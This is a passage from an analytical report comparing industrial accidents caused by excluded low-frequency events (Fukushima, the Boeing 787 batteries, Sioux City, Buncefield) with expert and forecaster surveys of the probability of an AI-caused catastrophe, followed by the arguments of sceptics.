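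The managers had practical reasons too. An earthquake in 2007 had shaken TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant harder than its design allowed, and they were busy trying to restart it. They also worried that a breakwater at Fukushima Daiichi might protect the plant but increase the danger to nearby villages. That was a good objection, but it did not apply to waterproofing the emergency generator rooms.

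TEPCO dealt with the Jogan tsunami in a similar way. The researchers who had modelled it wanted more evidence from sediments before they settled on the size of the earthquake. In December 2008 another expert told TEPCO that it could ignore the government warning only with positive evidence against it, and suggested looking for such sediments. The company's survey found traces of the tsunami 10 kilometres north of the plant and none to the south. The lack of traces near the plant itself proved little, because a cliff about 30 metres high had stood there until TEPCO cut it down to build the reactors.

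Some facts count in TEPCO's favour. Members of the society's committee whom it consulted in October 2008 raised no particular objection to waiting, and NISA did not ask for new defences after hearing about the Jogan results in 2009. The 2011 earthquake was also much larger than the one in the 2008 calculation, so it was partly luck that the calculated height of 15.7 metres was close to that of the real tsunami. In March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Muto and another former executive on charges of professional negligence. But a criminal conviction requires more than an imprudent decision, so the ruling does not settle whether waiting was good engineering.

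The Investigation Committee thought that TEPCO should have acted, because the record of past tsunamis was short and one very large tsunami could disable many safety systems at once. *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026), part of an independent review ten years after the accident, argues that managers should not overrule engineers without a valid reason when lives are at stake, and that owners should diversify their preparations. This seems right. Waiting for better science made sense for a breakwater that would not have been ready until 2012 anyway, but much less sense for watertight doors, or for spare batteries and pumps on high ground.

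#### Whether a frequency cutoff excluded the tsunami

TEPCO first overlooked the tsunami because the earthquake that would cause it was not on the list of sources considered. A 2008 calculation included that earthquake, but TEPCO decided to wait for the civil engineers and left the design unchanged. In neither case was the reason that TEPCO had calculated the tsunami's frequency and found it below a cutoff.

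A frequency cutoff might even have helped at Fukushima Daiichi. In 2010 government scientists estimated from sediments that tsunamis like Jogan recurred every 450 to 800 years (about 1 to 2 × 10⁻³ per year), and the Japan Society of Civil Engineers has since described the 2011 tsunami as a once-in-a-thousand-years event. Even the loosest natural-hazard value in the earlier table of national rules, 10⁻⁴ per year, would have required the plant to withstand an event ten times rarer than that. But the evidence for those recurrence times came late, and TEPCO's model of Jogan put the water just below the level of the main buildings, so an honest analyst in 2008 could still have got the frequency wrong.

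At 10⁻³ per year, the chance of such a tsunami during the four-year delay was about 0.4 per cent. A plant with a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year takes 40 years to accumulate the same chance of core damage.

The government's disaster council did exclude the event for its rarity, but without using a numerical cutoff. In 2006 its planning left out large earthquakes that were not known to have recurred, because the council reasoned that they must have long intervals and were therefore unlikely soon. This removed Jogan and the earthquakes off Fukushima, but kept a Hokkaido earthquake with an interval of about 500 years, because sediments there showed that it had recurred. The council had assumed that earthquakes were rare when it lacked evidence of how often they happened. After the accident, its experts acknowledged that leaving Jogan out had been a mistake.

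#### The flood and what changed

TEPCO gave NISA the results of its tsunami calculations on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami more than 15 metres high reached the site. The earthquake had already cut the plant off from the grid, and the water disabled 12 of its 13 emergency diesel generators, many of them in basements. Units 1 to 4 also lost most of their battery power. The cores of Units 1 to 3 melted, and more than 110,000 people left their homes.

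The staff had no instructions for losing all power, because since 1992 Japanese planning for severe accidents had covered only mechanical failures and human errors, not earthquakes or tsunamis. This omission may have mattered as much as the design height, since portable equipment and practice could have helped whatever caused the loss of power. Decisions during the accident also made it worse. At Unit 3, operators shut down a cooling system before they had another ready, and no water reached the reactor for more than six hours. According to the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, staff at the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant made sure that each replacement worked before switching to it.

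Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, whose rules require fixed and mobile equipment for accidents beyond the design basis, much as 10 CFR 50.155 does in the United States. The government's disaster experts now recommend planning for two sizes of tsunami, one that sea walls should stop and a much rarer one that people must escape. The civil engineers' society warns in its newer guidance that the methods do not give a universal maximum tsunami height, a caution missing from the 2002 edition. TEPCO now uses PRA for tsunamis, and *Tsunami PRA and Its Protective Measures at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Power Plant* (Souma, Imai and colleagues, 2026) describes this work for one reactor at the plant.

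### Onagawa and the other plants on the coast

The same tsunami struck three other nuclear plants. Synolakis and Kânoğlu give the estimates the plants' owners made before 2011 and the heights the water reached.

| Plant | Estimated height | Height in 2011 | Ground level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | 13.6 m | 13 m | 14.8 m |
| Fukushima Daiichi | 6.1 m | 13 m | 10 to 13 m |
| Fukushima Daini | 5.0 m | 9 m | 12 m |
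| Tokai Daini | 5.7 m | 5 m | 8 m |

(Their 13 metres for Daiichi is lower than the inquiry's figure because the height of a tsunami depends on where on the site it is measured.)

Onagawa was the closest of the four plants to the earthquake. Its owner, the Tohoku Electric Power Company, had used the same 2002 method as TEPCO but got a tsunami height more than twice as large, because under the method the two companies started from different earthquakes. Tohoku's engineers used magnitudes of 8.3 and 8.6, based on earthquakes off Sanriku, while TEPCO's used about 7.5.

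Onagawa was saved by its high ground level, which the company had fixed decades before the 2002 estimate. In 1968 its engineers interviewed local people and concluded that the highest likely tsunami was about 3 metres. They also knew of the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, though not how high the water had risen locally, and they chose a ground level of 14.8 metres. A plant built for the 3-metre estimate would have been deep under water. Onagawa lost four of its five grid connections and two of its eight diesel generators, and water entered one basement through a pump conduit, but the reactors shut down safely.

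The earthquake lowered the site by a metre, leaving it only about 80 centimetres above the water. The engineers of 1968 deserve credit for not relying on a short record, but a slightly larger tsunami might have flooded their plant and led to an inquiry there too.

Luck helped the other plants as well. The water at Fukushima Daini reached nearly twice the estimated height, but the plant did not melt down, partly because its main buildings stood on higher ground. At Tokai Daini, workers had finished a wall around the seawater pumps two days before the earthquake, and two of the plant's three diesel generators survived.

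### Boeing 787 batteries, 2013

The Boeing 787 was one of the first airliners to use large lithium-ion batteries. Before the aircraft entered service, Boeing estimated that a battery cell would vent, releasing smoke or hot fluid, about once in ten million flight hours. It treated overcharging as the only fault that could make a venting cell catch fire, and designed the charging system to make overcharging extremely improbable. To study short circuits inside a cell, engineers drove a nail into one. The cell gave off smoke but did not start a fire, and Boeing concluded that an internal short circuit would affect only the cell where it happened.

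In January 2013 a battery burned on a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later another battery failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, which made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the Boston fire, found that the whole fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours. At the estimated rate, the expected number of venting events was

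52,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.0052

and the chance of two or more was about one in 74,000. The observed rate was nearly 400 times the estimate. Two events are few, but even the lower end of the 95 per cent range is about 50 times the estimate, so bad luck is a poor explanation.

The NTSB concluded that one cell in the Boston battery had short-circuited internally and that the heat had spread to the others. It blamed Boeing for not designing for the worst effects of such a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing the omission during certification. Besides getting the frequency wrong, the analysis had left out the spread of heat between cells, so even a correct rate for a single cell would have been little help in estimating the risk of a fire that spread through the whole battery.

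The FAA grounded American 787s, and other authorities grounded theirs. Boeing put more insulation between the cells and enclosed each battery in a steel box that vents outside the aircraft. The aircraft returned to service that spring, although nobody had established what caused the short circuits. In January 2014 a cell vented on another 787 in Tokyo, and the damage stayed inside the battery. The new design does not depend on knowing how often cells fail, so an error in the estimated rate is much less dangerous.

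### Sioux City, 1989

The McDonnell Douglas DC-10 had three separate hydraulic systems to move its flight controls, and any one of them could keep the aircraft flying. The NTSB reported that the manufacturer, the FAA and United Airlines all considered the loss of all three so unlikely that pilots did not need a procedure for it. They based this judgement on the separation between the systems, but in the tail, near the third engine, pipes from all three ran close enough together for debris from one engine to reach them.

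A separate analysis covered the engine's fan disk, a heavy titanium wheel that held the front blades. The manufacturer had calculated, assuming the metal had no defects, that the disk could safely make 18,000 flights. Inspectors were supposed to find any cracks that formed.

On 19 July 1989 the disk in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart after about 15,500 flights. A manufacturing flaw had grown into a crack, which the airline's inspectors had missed the year before. Debris cut the hydraulic pipes, and all three systems lost their fluid. The crew steered by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft broke up on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 111 died by the NTSB's count.

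Multiplying the probabilities of separate failures gives too low a figure when the failures share a cause, as they did here. The single-failure rule did not prevent the accident, because regulators accepted that designers could only minimise the danger from a burst disk. There had also been warnings. In 1981 an engine burst on a Lockheed TriStar and disabled three of the aircraft's four hydraulic systems. In 1985 a Boeing 747 lost all four of its systems when its rear pressure wall gave way, and 520 people died.

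McDonnell Douglas added a valve that traps fluid in one hydraulic system if the pipes in the tail break, so the crew keeps some control. American authorities and airlines also improved engine disk inspections. NASA developed software that steers with the engines alone, and a test pilot used it to land an MD-11 in 1995, but airlines did not adopt it. In 2003 a missile disabled all the hydraulics of a cargo aircraft over Baghdad, and its crew landed it by adjusting the engines by hand.

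### Buncefield, 2005

British planners assumed that the worst credible accident at a petrol depot was a large pool of burning fuel. They calculated how far its heat would reach to advise on what people could build nearby. They left out a large explosion because they reasoned from physics that petrol vapour in the open would burn without producing much pressure. This reasoning did not depend on how often tanks overflowed.

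On Sunday 11 December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot, north of London, overflowed while a pipeline was filling it. The gauge had stuck, as it had done 14 times since August, and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow did not work. The petrol formed a low cloud of vapour that spread well beyond the site. The cloud exploded at about six in the morning, injuring 43 people and starting a fire that burned for days. Nobody died, but the neighbouring offices would have held many more people on a working day.

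Investigators estimated from the damage that the pressure in nearby car parks had reached 700 to 1,000 millibars, whereas a standard method would have predicted 20 to 50. Later research suggested that trees and undergrowth had sped up the flame, an effect that planners had not considered for an open site.

The official investigation board also listed earlier vapour explosions at fuel depots, including Newark in 1983, Naples in 1985 and Saint-Herblain in France in 1991. Planners could have learned from these that the physical argument had exceptions. Britain now advises against putting normally occupied buildings within 150 metres of large petrol tanks, and requires the tanks to have overfill protection that works independently of the gauge. Similar explosions occurred in October 2009 at depots in Puerto Rico and in Jaipur, India.

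### An engine mounting on the MD-11, 2025

A more recent accident also involved a judgement about consequences. In November 2025 a UPS MD-11 cargo aircraft lost its left engine and the structure holding it during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 15 people. The NTSB reported in January 2026 that a bearing in the engine's rear mounting had broken after fatigue cracks formed.

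Boeing, which had taken over the MD-11's original maker, had told airlines in 2011 about four earlier failures of this part on three aircraft. The failures were not too rare to notice, but Boeing set them aside because it had concluded that such a failure would not endanger a flight. When the NTSB reported these earlier failures, it had not yet determined the cause of the crash, and other damage to the mounting may also have contributed. The FAA grounded the remaining MD-11s until their owners had inspected them.

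### What case reports cannot show

These cases show several ways an analysis can leave out an event that later happens. They cannot show how often that occurs, because inquiry reports cover accidents, not the thousands of events that analysts dropped and that never happened.

Some accidents from the dropped group should happen even if every estimate is right. Suppose analysts at 400 reactors each drop 100 different events, each with a frequency of exactly 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year. Somewhere in the world, one of them will occur at a rate of

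400 × 100 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.02 per year

or once in 50 years. After it did, investigators would find that analysts had called the event too rare to study, and critics might reasonably suspect a mistake. But the analysts would have made none. If the true frequencies were ten times higher, there would be one such event every five years. Distinguishing the two requires a list of what everyone dropped, and analysts seldom publish one.

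The 787 is the best case for judging an estimate, because investigators had both a predicted rate and the number of hours flown. Even so, people noticed the estimate because it failed. If manufacturers had made 10,000 similar estimates, all correct, there would still be about a 13 per cent chance that at least one would look as bad as Boeing's by chance. But the physical evidence rules out coincidence here, because it showed that heat could spread from cell to cell, which Boeing had concluded would not happen.

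Selection also affects which warnings become known. After the Fukushima accident, investigators searched TEPCO's files for warnings of a large tsunami and found the 2008 calculation. Other owners may have similar calculations for floods and earthquakes that have never happened, but nobody has counted them. The 2008 result therefore looks more decisive now than it could have then. This is a reason to be cautious about blaming the managers, but a weak excuse for doing nothing, since cheap precautions can be worthwhile even if most warnings are false.

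A fairer sample would include every plant, whether or not it had an accident. The four plants on the Japanese coast form a very small sample of this kind. The water exceeded the owner's estimate at two of them, and only one had a meltdown. American plants provide a larger sample because they redid their hazard estimates after Fukushima, and many of the new estimates were higher. These results are better evidence that the old estimates were too low than any single accident, although they compare calculations with other calculations rather than with real floods.

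## How likely forecasters judge an AI catastrophe to be

No AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, so analysts cannot calculate a rate from past accidents. The published probabilities are opinions, mostly from AI researchers and practised forecasters. The median answers in the main studies range from 0.38 per cent to 10 per cent.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related threats, and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or cut the world's population below 5,000, by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38 per cent among superforecasters and 3 per cent among AI experts.

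Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow experts or fellow superforecasters, and finally joined mixed groups. They typically spent dozens of hours on this, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament* explains that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill were meant to bring the two groups toward agreement. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views, although FRI paid prizes for persuasive arguments.

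The disagreement was mostly about the distant future. Participants who worried most about AI and those who worried least gave similar forecasts on 45 shorter-term questions, so events over the next few years may not show who is right. FRI later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent.

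### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the October 2023 round, which drew 2,778 respondents, about 15 per cent of those invited. In one question, AI Impacts asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. This outcome is broader than the tournament's, because it includes cases where people survive but lose all control over their future.

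Some other respondents were asked only about the next 100 years, and their median answer was also 5 per cent. Others were asked only about catastrophes in which humans fail to control AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. A catastrophe from one cause can't be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause, so the higher median must come from the wording or from chance differences between the groups.

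AI Impacts ran its newest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent.

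The median doubled in little more than a year, but opinion probably changed much less. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when a few respondents change their minds. Across three versions of the new question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent. If a few in every hundred had answered 5 per cent instead, the median would have dropped below 10 per cent. The mean on the general question rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

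In the same survey, wording affected dates even more. Researchers gave a 50% chance by 2042 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but put the date for automating every occupation at 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. If respondents can be this inconsistent about dates, their percentages for extinction also need a wide margin of error.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10.0 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower spread than among human experts. These answers only weakly support the human figure, because language models learn from human-written text, probably including reports of earlier surveys.

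### The newest questions

In late spring 2026, FRI asked experts, forecasters and the public about an AI-caused catastrophe less extreme than extinction, one that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13 per cent, more than five times their figure for extinction. In a September 2026 article, which Insider.gr published in Greek, Bloomberg calls FRI's surveys the best attempt it knows of to answer whether AI will kill everyone. Bloomberg itself concludes that AI probably won't, but that the odds are still worryingly high.

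*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports another new survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This policy preference does not measure how likely they think a catastrophe is, since someone could hold it after putting the risk at 1 per cent or at 50 per cent.

### Converting the answers to yearly rates

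To compare the tournament's figure with an engineering cutoff, an analyst can spread it evenly over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100:

0.0038 ÷ 77 = about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year

That is about 50 times the cutoff of 10⁻⁶ per year used in nuclear screening. The experts' 3 per cent comes to about 4 × 10⁻⁴ per year, or 400 times the cutoff. Even the 0.12 per cent from the sceptics in FRI's later project comes to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or 16 times the cutoff. AI Impacts' general question has no end date, so an analyst must assume one to convert its answers to a yearly rate. The 100-year version gives about 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year.

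Spreading the risk evenly hides the superforecasters' views on timing. They also gave forecasts for 2030 and 2050, and subtracting each median from the next gives a rough rate for each period.

| Period | Chance of AI-caused extinction in the period | Average rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to 2030 | 0.0001% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.03% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.35% | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |

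The rate in the first period is below the cutoff, so an analyst who compared only the current year's risk with 10⁻⁶ would have dropped AI from the analysis until 2030. Yet the superforecasters' figure for the whole period to 2100 is 3,800 times their figure for 2030. The choice of year hardly matters for a reactor whose annual risk stays about the same, but it matters a great deal for a technology that is still developing, especially if precautions take years to prepare.

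#### Why the comparison is imperfect

The nuclear cutoff applies to an estimated frequency at one plant. If an event had a frequency of 10⁻⁶ per year at each of 400 reactors, it would occur at one of them about once every 2,500 years, and in principle a long enough record could show whether the estimate was right. The forecasters' figure is a degree of belief about extinction in a single century, which nobody can repeat to measure how often extinction occurs.

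A forecaster's probability can also behave differently from a frequency over time. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 99.62 per cent chance that advanced AI is harmless and a 0.38 per cent chance that it will certainly cause extinction before 2100. This forecaster would give the superforecasters' median answer, but a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year would describe neither possibility. The 0.38 per cent measures the forecaster's doubt about which possibility is true, and research could reduce that doubt without any change in the technology.

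The comparison also sets a frequency for a single plant against a figure for AI that covers the whole world. Across those 400 reactors, an event just at the cutoff would occur 4 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, eight times the yearly figure for AI. However, that event would damage only one plant, whereas the AI event would end humanity.

Engineers' frequencies sometimes rest on expert judgment too. A panel of experts produced the volcano estimate that kept molten rock among the hazards in the Yucca Mountain assessment. The volcanologists could date past eruptions near the site, but AI forecasters have no comparable record of past events, which is one reason some critics say their estimates should not guide policy.

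If AI Impacts surveyed 100,000 AI researchers, it could measure their median opinion very precisely, but that opinion could still be wrong by a factor of 100. A survey can show how much informed people disagree, and here they disagree widely. In AI Impacts' newest round, about half of the researchers gave a probability below 10 per cent, while 26 per cent gave one of 25 per cent or more.

### Percentages and odds

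FRI also surveyed 912 college graduates who had not taken part in the tournament. Answering in percentages, they gave median estimates of 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, FRI first showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning during one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

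| Outcome by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as odds, after the examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

When the two answers for AI are spread over 77 years, the first is about 260 times the nuclear cutoff and the second is about 1/2,300 of it. If someone used these answers for screening, whether AI stayed in the analysis would depend on the format of the question.

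Both formats may have pushed people toward particular answers. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write "1 per cent" because smaller percentages feel unnatural, while someone who has just read the examples about lightning and presidents may choose a number in the millions because numbers that size feel natural. FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A fairer test would show some people the same rare events as percentages and others more common events as odds.

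The tournament did not test its superforecasters or experts in this way. In a discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, FRI's summary of the results, an FRI employee said the effect was probably smaller for them, because superforecasters use probabilities regularly and most experts already had considered views. That is plausible, but the public's answers moved by a factor of 600,000, and a much smaller effect would still matter. A shift by a factor of 50 would bring the superforecasters' average yearly rate down to the cutoff, and a factor of 400 would do the same for the experts.

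FRI's background material on AI may also have anchored the experts' estimates. It listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5 per cent, and participants may have hesitated to give a figure far from that.

### Who answered

People who attend an event about AI risk are a highly self-selected sample. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's median answer to an adapted version of AI Impacts' question was between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to self-selection and partly to changes in the question and more than two years of AI progress.

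Interviews with laboratory staff have a similar problem. In a video series by the campaign and research group Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10 per cent or more. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Smartmania's Czech report on the series, notes that Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented.

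About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in extinction, though nobody has measured how much this changed the medians.

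The direction of any bias in AI Impacts' surveys is harder to guess. Worried researchers may be more likely to answer, but researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. Studying the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may choose to study them.

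The response rate was 10 per cent, so the missing answers could change the result a lot. If every researcher who did not reply would have said 1 per cent, the median for the whole group would be 1 per cent instead of 10. Over a century, that is still about 10⁻⁴ per year, or 100 times the nuclear cutoff. The median would fall below the cutoff only if most of those who did not reply put the risk over the century below one in 10,000. That seems unlikely if they answer in percentages, but when the public answered in odds, their estimates were far below one in 10,000.

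### Incentives and the forecasters' record

FRI could pay people for accurate forecasts about 2024, but not for correctly predicting extinction in 2100, because no one would be alive to receive the money. For questions beyond 2030, it rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say. This gave them a reason to understand one another's views, but it rewarded accurate forecasts only if the group was right.

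The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088 per cent, still about 11 times the cutoff. Superforecasters outscored experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts together. Their scores are therefore weak evidence that the lower figure is closer to the truth.

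Comparing the forecasts with what has happened since is a better check. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated progress on four of these, which were about how well AI would do in tests.

| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
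|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters did clearly worse here, but the four failures are not independent, because anyone who expected AI to advance slowly in general would have missed all of them. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both had been too optimistic about technologies such as green hydrogen. Individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming either that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

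The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. There is therefore no good reason in this record to prefer the low estimates just because superforecasters made them, or the high ones just because experts expected faster progress.

AI has advanced faster than the superforecasters expected, which probably should raise their 0.38 per cent forecast, but a survey taken after the tournament gives no reliable way to work out how far. The 78 superforecasters who answered it had given a median forecast of 0.225 per cent for AI-caused extinction by 2100. Asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or to change the world as profoundly, would arrive by 2070, they gave a median of 1 per cent for extinction by 2100. But the second figure covers extinction from any cause, which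 the tournament's superforecasters had already put at 1 per cent without the assumption.

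## The argument that an AI catastrophe is too unlikely to act on

People who think governments should not act on forecasts of an AI catastrophe give different reasons. Some believe the probability is tiny. Others believe nobody can estimate it well enough to guide policy, or that weighing a tiny chance of a vast loss is bad reasoning. Some accept that the risk may be large but doubt that any one action would change it. These reasons can conflict, since someone who thinks every estimate is worthless has no basis for saying that the probability is tiny.

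### The claim that the probability is tiny

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now runs AMI Labs, is among the most confident sceptics. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said current systems are not clever enough to control people, and that outside mathematics and software they mostly reproduce what humans already know. He also expects AI to improve gradually in many separate fields, so he thinks no system could suddenly appear with the power to take over.

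The point about current systems is weak evidence about later ones. LeCun says that robots will need a completely new kind of AI that can predict what happens next, and his company is trying to build it. His expectation of gradual progress matters more, because gradual progress would give people time to notice and correct problems. But they would still have to use that time, which TEPCO did not do in the almost three years between its 15.7-metre calculation and the tsunami.

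LeCun has said that AI is less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid. By the formula Fiely and colleagues use, objects more than ten kilometres wide hit the Earth about 8 × 10⁻⁹ times a year, or a little under once in a million centuries. If LeCun's argument had a one in 20 chance of being wrong, and a catastrophe had a one in 100 chance of following if it was, the risk would be about 600 times the chance of such an impact in a century. He may well be right that AI is safe, but an argument about how technology usually develops cannot support a figure as low as the one for asteroids, which rests on physics and a long record of impacts.

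Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, makes the more limited claim that superintelligent machines will not kill everyone by 2030. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he accepts that AI already does harm and that such machines will presumably exist one day. Even a superintelligent machine with a motive would have to overcome human resistance and reach every person, and Marcus says he has never seen a convincing explanation of how it would do so. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026), analysts at RAND, an American research institute, similarly found that an AI system would need four distinct capabilities to threaten extinction, and that the threat would develop slowly enough for people to respond.

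People who worry about AI often reply that a beginner can expect to lose to a chess champion without being able to predict the moves. This is a fair answer to someone who demands to know exactly how a catastrophe would happen, but it assumes that people and machines are already opponents, which is part of what Marcus disputes. His objection is much stronger against extinction than against lesser disasters. Killing a tenth of humanity would not require hunting down survivors on remote islands, so someone could accept his whole argument about extinction and still want protection against a catastrophe that kills 800 million people.

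### The claim that the estimates are too unreliable

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has a sound way to estimate the risk. They do not claim to know that it is small. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic.

A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting similar past events, as a car insurer does. The insurer's estimate might change by 20 per cent depending on which drivers it counts, which is good enough for setting prices. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these contains any information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

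A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones, and physicists can work out how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. No comparable theory covers technological progress and government decisions.

That leaves personal judgement, which the forecaster might defend by pointing to a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor show how little such a record proves about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the truth, while the other never goes below 1 per cent. They differ on only one event in 100, and then by less than a percentage point, so their scores are almost identical. The number of forecasts needed to tell them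 apart is roughly

1 ÷ 0.01⁴ = 100 million, with a logarithmic score

1 ÷ 0.01⁶ = one trillion, with a score based on squared errors

A forecaster who gives a one-in-a-million event a 1 per cent chance could therefore have an excellent record. The opposite error is easier to detect, since a forecaster who gives an event no chance gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score if it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this asymmetry encourages uncertain forecasters to report the high end of their range. They also suspect that people who already fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

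Some forecasters admit that their estimates have little basis. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent over a few decades, and IBTimes UK reports that he calls this a gut feeling.

#### Resilience as an alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor do not conclude that governments should do nothing. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend policies that build resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep functioning. They sort these policies into four groups:

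- strengthening society in general, for example by protecting the free press
- building knowledge and capacity, through research on AI risks, transparency rules and more technical expertise in government
- preparing for specific dangers, with early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading AI widely, through competition and openly released models, so that defenders have it too

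They call the first three groups "no regret" policies, which would help whatever AI turns out to be. They acknowledge that spreading AI widely could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they want governments to be ready to change course.

They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few companies because the limit would get harder to enforce as training becomes cheaper, and because a flaw in one model would affect every product that depended on it. Engineers find the same common-cause problem in reactors and aircraft. In May 2026 they argued further against emergency powers over AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which also discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. That reluctance is a practical weakness in their proposal, because its defences need funding to work.

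#### Replies to the unreliability argument

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that stating beliefs as probabilities lets people track who predicts AI progress accurately. She adds that it complements other tools, such as scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, and support forecasts of AI milestones, such as results on ability tests or economic effects, because those forecasts soon prove right or wrong. The remaining disagreement is over whether skill at predicting milestones carries over to predicting extinction, and the 2022 tournament gave little sign that it does.

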